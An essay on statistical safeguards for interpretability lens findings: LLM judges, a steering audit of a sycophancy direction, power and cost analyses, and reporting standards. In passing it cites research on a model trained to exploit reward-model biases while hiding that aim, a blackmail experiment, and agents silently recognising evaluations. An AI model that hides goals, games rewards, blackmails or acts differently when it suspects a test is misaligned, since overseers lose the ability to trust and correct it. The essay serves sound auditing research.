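Researchers often have a language model, called a *judge*, label the text that a steered model writes. Presa and Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, steered Llama 3.1 8B with sparse autoencoder features and had five judges decide which of 12 emotions each text expressed. As a control, they also steered with random features. For one of these, a majority of the judges labeled six of seven texts "confusion", enough for it to count as a feature for that emotion, although the texts were actually incoherent.

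A panel of judges smooths out individual quirks, such as one judge reading dread where the others read horror, but it does not remove an error that all the judges share. In this case the judges also had to choose one of the 12 emotions, so they had to assign an emotion even to nonsense. Presa and Oliveira now include two random features in every such test. Letting judges answer "incoherent" would be another easy safeguard. A lens study could easily make the same mistake by steering against "understand" and asking a judge whether the model seems confused.

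A judge also needs checking against people. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) had three people rate 1,368 replies, mostly from steered models, and compared a judge's labels with theirs. They measured agreement with *macro-F1*, which averages a score from 0 to 1 over all the categories and penalises both missed and false labels. The judge scored 0.562, below the 0.80 they had required in advance, so they based their confirmatory conclusions about these replies on the human ratings.

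### The SteerCheck audit

Luo and colleagues made that comparison in a preregistered audit from August 2026, which tested whether a steering effect is specific to the intended concept. The audit did not use a lens, so applying it to J-lens vectors is a proposal by analogy. They built a direction against *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the truth, by averaging the differences between hidden states for paired replies. They added it to one layer of Qwen3-14B and measured how far it shifted the model's preference between two answers on 128 items.

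They compared it with 320 directions from each of three null families:

- *Isotropic* directions point anywhere in the residual stream.
- *PCA* directions lie within the eight directions in which the hidden states vary most.
- *Sign-randomised* directions use the same pairs of replies as the real direction, but a coin toss decides which reply to subtract from the other.

Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so the researchers scaled each vector until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount, a Kullback–Leibler divergence between 0.09 and 0.11. They did not use the behaviour under study to set the scale.

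For each family, the direction had to pass two tests at a level of 0.01 after Holm's correction, one of its average effect and one of its seventh-lowest effect among the 128 items. The second test was meant to catch a direction that helps on average across the items but has the opposite effect on a minority of them. An initial run with 100 directions per family could not have passed, because the smallest possible corrected p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03.

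The real direction had an average effect of 4.23.

| Null family | 95th percentile of effects | Directions above 4.23 | Corrected p-value | Cosine with the real direction at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| PCA | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25% |

The direction passed the test of the average effect against the first two families and narrowly failed it against the third. It failed the test of the weakest effects against all three, so it failed the audit overall.

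The last column helps explain the narrow failure. Random signs should remove the concept, but many of the resulting directions closely resemble the original. All four that beat it had a cosine similarity above 0.80 with it. If the differences $d_i$ between paired replies lie mostly along one axis $u$, random signs leave a small surplus along that axis, and rescaling magnifies it. The cosines have a standard deviation of roughly

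$$A = \frac{\text{rms}(d_i \cdot u)}{\text{rms}(\lVert d_i \rVert)},$$

where rms is the root mean square over pairs. For this direction $A$ was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. Adding pairs does not help, because the surplus and the total length shrink at the same rate. The test can still be valid, but it partly compares the direction with near-copies of itself. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the cosines between the null directions and the real one.

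Isotropic random directions have the opposite weakness. They produced 26% of the real direction's effect on average, although they are nearly perpendicular to it. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the real one produced 73%. Having a larger effect than random directions therefore does not show that the intended concept is responsible, since a loosely related concept might do almost as well. Researchers who steer along "fake" in a lens study should also test directions for words such as "fictional" and "wrong".

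A further test presented each of 64 facts twice, once with a user who was wrong and once with a user who was right. It used two models and two scoring methods. When the user was wrong, steering improved the score in all four combinations, so a test with only mistaken users would have counted four successes. When the user was right, steering made the score worse in three of the four. The direction seems to have made these models oppose the user instead of correcting errors.

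A direction can pass the audit. One that makes a model continue English text in French passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and one against toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of these three passes held under a check that allowed a slight departure from the assumptions of the sign-randomised test.

Luo and colleagues warn that failing their six-test gate is not evidence that a direction has no effect. They had not measured how often the test of the weakest effects detects a real effect. If each test had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the tests were independent, a real effect would pass all six only 26% of the time. The sycophancy direction clearly had an effect, because reversing it moved the average from 4.23 to −3.90.

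Failed interventions on J-lens vectors need the same caution. When Qwen 3.6 27B calculates a least common multiple, "gcd" (greatest common divisor) appears in its readouts. Blank, Bhatia and Nanda found that the J-lens vector for "gcd" had no causal effect. They then averaged hidden states to build vectors for particular values of the divisor, and replaced the vector for 9 with the vector for 3. The model now gave the least common multiple of 27 and 90 as 810 instead of 270, the result of dividing their product by 3 instead of 9. The "gcd" readout had therefore reflected a real step in the calculation, even though intervening on its J-lens vector had no effect.

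## Exploration, confirmation and what to report

Researchers use lens readouts in two ways. In *exploration*, they browse readouts for ideas about what a model might be doing. In *confirmation*, they fix a claim and test it on data they have not yet examined. Most statistical safeguards serve confirmation, and because they take effort, it is useful to know when a lens finding needs them.

### The argument for testing

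The argument that researchers should test a lens finding before they assert it has five premises:

1. A lens returns words whether or not a claim about the model is true.
2. Researchers look at so many readouts that some fitting words will turn up anyway.
3. People cannot reliably tell these words from informative ones by looking.
4. Somebody will act on the claim, so a false one does harm.
5. Statistical tests can catch false claims at a reasonable cost.

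A lens ranks its whole vocabulary for any vector, so it always returns some words. A large search will find fitting words more easily for some claims than for others. In a scenario about fraud, "fake" could appear for many reasons, while the steps of a calculation are much less likely to appear in the right order by chance.

People sometimes misjudge readouts. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, a lens score reflected only the prompts' opening word, though it seemed to detect awareness from the first token. But some differences are too large to need a test. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude not to think about a concept while it copied a sentence. Words beginning with "fail" reached the top five in 93% of 40 trials, compared with 17% for the model before assistant training. They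 never appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept.

That difference is convincing without a p-value. It is unclear whether the model noticed that it had failed to suppress the thought, or whether an instruction to suppress thoughts brings up such words by itself. Gurnee and colleagues say that their evidence does not distinguish between these explanations, and a significance test would not either.

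How much harm a false claim does depends on how it is used. An auditor who reads a transcript because of a misleading word in the lens output loses a few minutes, but a published claim that a model hides its suspicions can affect decisions about whether to release the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which makes the general case for statistical testing, exempts exploratory work because its purpose is to generate hypotheses.

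Méloux and colleagues also argue that testing takes little effort. This is mostly true of lenses, although writing good matched prompts takes skill and time. They respond to the objection that interpretability needs better methods instead of statistics by arguing that many of the proposed improvements, such as random baselines, are statistical. This only partly answers the objection, because a lens that can output whole phrases fixes an error that no test would remove, though its findings need testing too.

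The argument therefore holds for claims that researchers assert, especially claims about modest differences. It does not require a test for every interesting readout.

### The case for exploring first

Neel Nanda, in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (July 2026), considers the Jacobian lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses and less useful for validating them. He expects many false positives, both from errors in the method and from people misreading it. He would run the lens early in an investigation and treat a striking readout as some evidence, but not conclusive. The example with planted search results impressed him because he would not have thought of a prompt injection on first reading the transcript.

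It is harder to measure how often a lens suggests a true explanation that people would have missed. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of *reward models* and to hide this aim. Reward models are programs that score answers during training. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even for unrelated prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared there for a comparison model. But Gurnee and colleagues knew the model's aim when they counted those two words. An auditor who didn't know the aim would have had to pick them out of lists full of words such as "chat" and "assistant".

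The same team's test of an automated auditor mostly measured validation, because the auditor was given 18 claims about six transcripts and used readouts to judge them. On four transcripts, it did about as well with the Jacobian lens as with the tool that turns hidden states into written descriptions. On the other two, it did worse with the lens. This is a respectable result for a method with a reputation for weak validation, although the correct answers came from a study that used the other tool. To measure hypothesis generation, researchers could give auditors transcripts without claims, provide readouts to half the auditors, and count the true explanations and false leads from each group.

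### What a miss costs

*Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects a real effect, and a stricter cutoff lowers it. The usual 5% limit on false positives can be a poor choice in a safety audit, where a missed problem may do far more harm than a false alarm.

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 transcripts, and 100 of them contain a serious problem that only a close reading can reveal. Reading a transcript costs $20, and missing a problem costs $4,000. Lens scores are normally distributed with the same spread in transcripts with and without a problem, but average 1.5 standard deviations higher in those with a problem, which gives an AUC of about 0.86. The auditor reads every transcript that scores above a cutoff.

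| Harmless transcripts flagged | Problems found (power) | Transcripts to read | Cost of reading | Cost of misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 of 100 | 16 | $320 | $376,000 | $376,000 |
| 5% | 44 of 100 | 539 | $11,000 | $224,000 | $235,000 |
| 39% | 89 of 100 | 3,950 | $79,000 | $44,000 | $123,000 |
| 100% | 100 of 100 | 10,000 | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |

A transcript is worth reading when the probability of a problem, multiplied by the cost of missing it, exceeds the cost of reading. Here that means any probability above 20/4,000, or 0.5%, the cutoff in the third row. This cutoff is the cheapest option even though about 98% of the transcripts it flags are harmless.

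A weaker score saves much less. The best lens score in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* had a median AUC of 0.717. At that AUC, the cheapest cutoff would cost about $177,000, which is $23,000 less than reading everything.

When the auditor wants to publish a claim about one transcript, however, a false positive is worse than a miss, because a flag that is right 2% of the time is useless as evidence for that claim.

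### Small samples and cheap runs

Early brain-imaging studies had few participants and little data. Citing Button and colleagues (2013) and Marek and colleagues (2022), Méloux and colleagues write that this made overfitting and spurious associations worse. Low statistical power makes researchers more likely to miss real effects, and it also makes positive results less trustworthy. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses at a cutoff of 0.05, and 100 of the effects are real. The other 900 tests produce about 45 false positives. At 80% power, the tests also detect 80 real effects, so 64% of the positive results are correct. At 20% power, they detect only 20, and the share falls to 31%.

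Low power also makes replication less likely. If two studies each have a power of 20%, both will detect a real effect only 4% of the time, so the literature will seem full of contradictions even when nobody has made a mistake.

Lens researchers can run a model thousands of times for little money. This solves the problem only if the runs differ in the way that matters for the claim. Suppose a study samples $m$ replies to each of $n$ prompts, and replies to the same prompt have a correlation of $\rho$. The study is then worth

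$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent replies. In the blackmail experiment, Gurnee and colleagues sampled 30 replies to each of six prompts under each condition. If $\rho$ were 0.3, those 180 replies would be worth about 19 independent ones, and no number of further replies to the same prompts could raise this above 20.

New prompts help more, as long as they do not all come from a few templates. A claim about language models in general also requires testing several independently trained models, no matter how many prompts each one receives.

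Running a model takes little compute, so researchers can easily test many prompts. With enough prompts, even a trivial difference has a tiny p-value, including one caused by the first word of the prompt. Researchers who vary their scenarios widely can avoid the shortage of data that limited brain imaging, but they still need good controls.

### Can an intervention replace the test?

An intervention with a clear effect may be stronger evidence than any p-value. Swaps like "spider" and "ant" changed the answer as predicted in most trials, which chance could hardly explain.

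The blackmail experiment is less clear because the researchers chose the words to ablate from readouts of the same six prompts they tested, so the ablation might do less in other scenarios. With only six prompts, a permutation test that swapped the two conditions prompt by prompt could not give a p-value below about 0.016, even if blackmail had risen for all six.

### Critics of the reforms

Psychology responded to its false positives with preregistration, larger samples and corrections for multiple comparisons, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that interpretability can learn from this. Hullman (2026) argues that reformers have oversold some of these practices in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, which is about AI systems that review scientific papers. She accepts that preregistration, replication and robustness checks can prompt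 useful thought, but says nobody has established them as general measures of scientific quality.

Hullman argues, correctly, that using data twice does not in itself invalidate a result, as long as the calculation accounts for every choice that depended on the data. The permutation test on the maximum is an example. Preregistration is most useful when nobody could list all those choices, for instance after a week of browsing readouts. Even then, it protects readers only if somebody compares the plan with the paper. She cites an analysis of 201 articles in PLOS journals, only 14% of which had a review that mentioned looking at the preregistration.

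She also argues that replication is neither necessary nor sufficient for a result to be true. A false effect can replicate when every study shares the same error. For example, a lens that favours "fake" because its token vector is long will do so in every laboratory. A real effect can fail to replicate if the new study is too small. Agreement among 80% of reasonable analyses also doesn't make a claim 80% likely to be true, because the analyses are not a random sample and may share a mistake.

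Hullman worries more broadly that researchers will put their effort into whatever reviewers reward and neglect things that are harder to check, such as better theories. Compulsory preregistration would also put exploratory work at a disadvantage. These are good reasons not to let a checklist decide which lens papers deserve attention, but much weaker reasons for a researcher to skip a test relevant to her claim.

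As an alternative, she asks people to state what a signal is supposed to reveal, which decision it should inform and when it would mislead. In an example based on a collection of psychology studies, knowing whether a result was significant or had replicated helped in judging the signal-to-noise ratio, but not in deciding whether the reported direction of the effect was right. Researchers could ask the same questions about each safeguard for lenses.

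### One claim from sighting to report

An invented example again uses the software agent that receives a request to delete old files. A researcher browses 60 transcripts with a Jacobian lens and finds one in which "staged" ranks fourth in a middle layer at the last token of the request. The request came from an address ending in "example.com", a domain people normally use only in documentation. Neither the agent's reasoning nor its reply mentions a test.

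At this stage she can write: "While browsing 60 transcripts, we saw 'staged' rank fourth in one of them. We have not tested what this means."

She hypothesizes that an unexplained clue that a request is staged makes words about staging more probable in the lens output before the agent writes anything. She lists ten such words, leaving out "test" because it is common in agents' work. For each word, she finds a control word that the lens returns equally often on ordinary text. The score is the average log-probability of the ten words minus that of the ten controls.

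She writes requests in pairs, with the suspicious address in both versions. One version has a sentence explaining that a privacy filter replaces real addresses, and the other has an equally long sentence explaining that the filter sorts messages by date. The null hypothesis is that the average score is the same in both versions, as it should be if the words merely reflect the address.

The pairs come from 60 templates with different tasks and clues. She uses 20 of the templates to settle the word list and other details. A colleague writes the other 40 and withholds them until she has published her plan. She fits the lens on generic text and makes no further use of the transcripts she browsed.

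She tests three bands of layers and corrects for the multiple tests with the permutation test on the maximum, at a familywise error rate of 5%. If the true difference in one band is half its standard deviation across templates, she has a little over an 80% chance of detecting it with 40 templates and about a 50% chance with 20.

Her persistence rule requires the difference to stay positive with a lens refitted on other text and in each of three rewordings of the requests. A real difference of that size would almost always pass. She does not require the difference to hold across a run of consecutive layers, because the relevant content might appear only briefly.

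For the intervention, she removes the J-lens vectors of the ten words and counts how often the agent deletes files without asking for confirmation. She predicts that the removal will increase these deletions when the clue has no innocent explanation, and that the increase will be larger than in the explained version and larger than when she removes the control words instead. She also runs the agent with the ten words forbidden in its output, to check that the effect does not come from what it writes.

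The main analysis includes every test prompt, even those where the agent later mentions a test. Dropping those prompts could remove more from one version than from the other. The researcher separately reports the cases where the agent never mentions a test.

| Result | What she can write |
|---|---|
| No significant difference | "We did not detect a difference. The 95% interval runs from −0.27 to 0.37 standard deviations." |
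| Significant, but fails the persistence rule | "The difference did not hold when we refitted the lens or reworded the requests. We consider it unconfirmed." |
| Significant and persistent, but the intervention has no clear effect | "Unexplained clues raised words about staging. We found no evidence that the agent's behaviour depends on these directions." |
| Significant and persistent, and the intervention works as predicted | "Unexplained clues raised words about staging, and in these tasks the agent's caution partly depends on the corresponding directions." |
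| No significant difference, but the intervention works | "Removing these directions changed the agent's behaviour, although the readouts did not differ detectably. This needs a new test." |

None of these sentences implies that the model silently recognised a test. The first result does not rule this out, though, since the lens may have missed the relevant content.

To claim that the model recognized the test, she needs evidence that does not come from the lens. She could ask the model in separate runs whether the request was a test. The UK AI Security Institute did something similar, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Without being asked, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for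 Opus 4.5. A model can therefore identify tests it does not mention, but its answer to a later question does not prove that it noticed during the task.

If the lens score, the answers and the agent's caution all rose and fell together across several kinds of clue, she could write that the results "support silent recognition of a test in this model". She should also mention the main remaining alternative explanation, that the agent becomes cautious about any unexplained oddity.

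### What a lens paper should report

In 2017 a committee of the Organization for Human Brain Mapping, known as COBIDAS, published reporting standards for brain-imaging studies, covering experimental design through data sharing. A similar list for lenses would cover the items below. Several lens papers from 2026 already meet some of them.

| Item to report | Met in 2026? |
|---|---|
| The kind of claim, and whether the study explored or confirmed it | Partly: Gurnee and colleagues mark some interpretations as tentative |
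| The model, the lens and the text used to fit it | Yes: Sutradhar and Roger describe their 24 generic reasoning texts |
| The layers, positions, words and rank cutoff, with reasons | Often: *U-Space* fixes its layer in advance |
| A plan published before the test | Rarely: one example is a reader's comment under Nanda's review |
| Every option searched | Partly: *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* lists 22 lens scores and 11 positions |
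| Null models and controls | Often: Ni and Zou use a control word in every measurement |
| The correction or the held-out test | Sometimes: Davide and Collovà correct for 12 risk categories |
| The independent unit, the sample size and the power | Power calculations seem rare |
| Effect sizes with intervals for each set of prompts | Yes: *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* gives them for four sets |
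| Results below the cutoff | Partly: *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* gives the lowest-scoring tokens too |
| Failed tests and unreadable cells | Partly: Nanda reports failed replications |
| Code, prompts and full ranks | Partly: Gurnee and colleagues released their code and prompts |

Describing the lens takes little space. Sutradhar and Roger state that they cut each text to 128 tokens and fitted layers 8 to 32 of the model's 36. They also say where their word list came from, so readers can see that it might favour one model. *REVEAL* (2026), a study of AI agents, used existing lenses and states that it did not refit them on the data it analysed.

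A list of the options searched is most useful when the baseline gets the same search. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* compares a model trained to answer questions about hidden states with the same model without that training. On the trained model's best measure, the median AUC was 0.632 for the trained model and 0.362 for the untrained one. The gap was much smaller when the untrained model was also given its own best measure out of the same 18, where it reached 0.580.

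Taylor and colleagues recommend showing both the size and the statistical strength of effects that fall below the cutoff. Hiding these weaker results makes studies look more contradictory than they are, because a small difference can put the same effect just above the cutoff in one study and just below it in another. They cite a 2023 reanalysis of the brain scans that 70 teams had analysed in different ways, which showed that the teams agreed more than people had appreciated once the weaker results were visible.

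*U-Space* does something similar for lenses. It bases its main results on the layer fixed in advance but also plots the performance of all the other layers, so readers can see how much the choice of layer matters.

A larger gap in reporting is how often cells are unreadable. Gurnee and colleagues warn that they cannot make sense of the top words at some layers and positions, and that they have not measured this systematically. A simple remedy would be to draw a few hundred cells at random, have people who have not seen the prompts judge whether each cell's top words suggest a topic, and publish the share that do.
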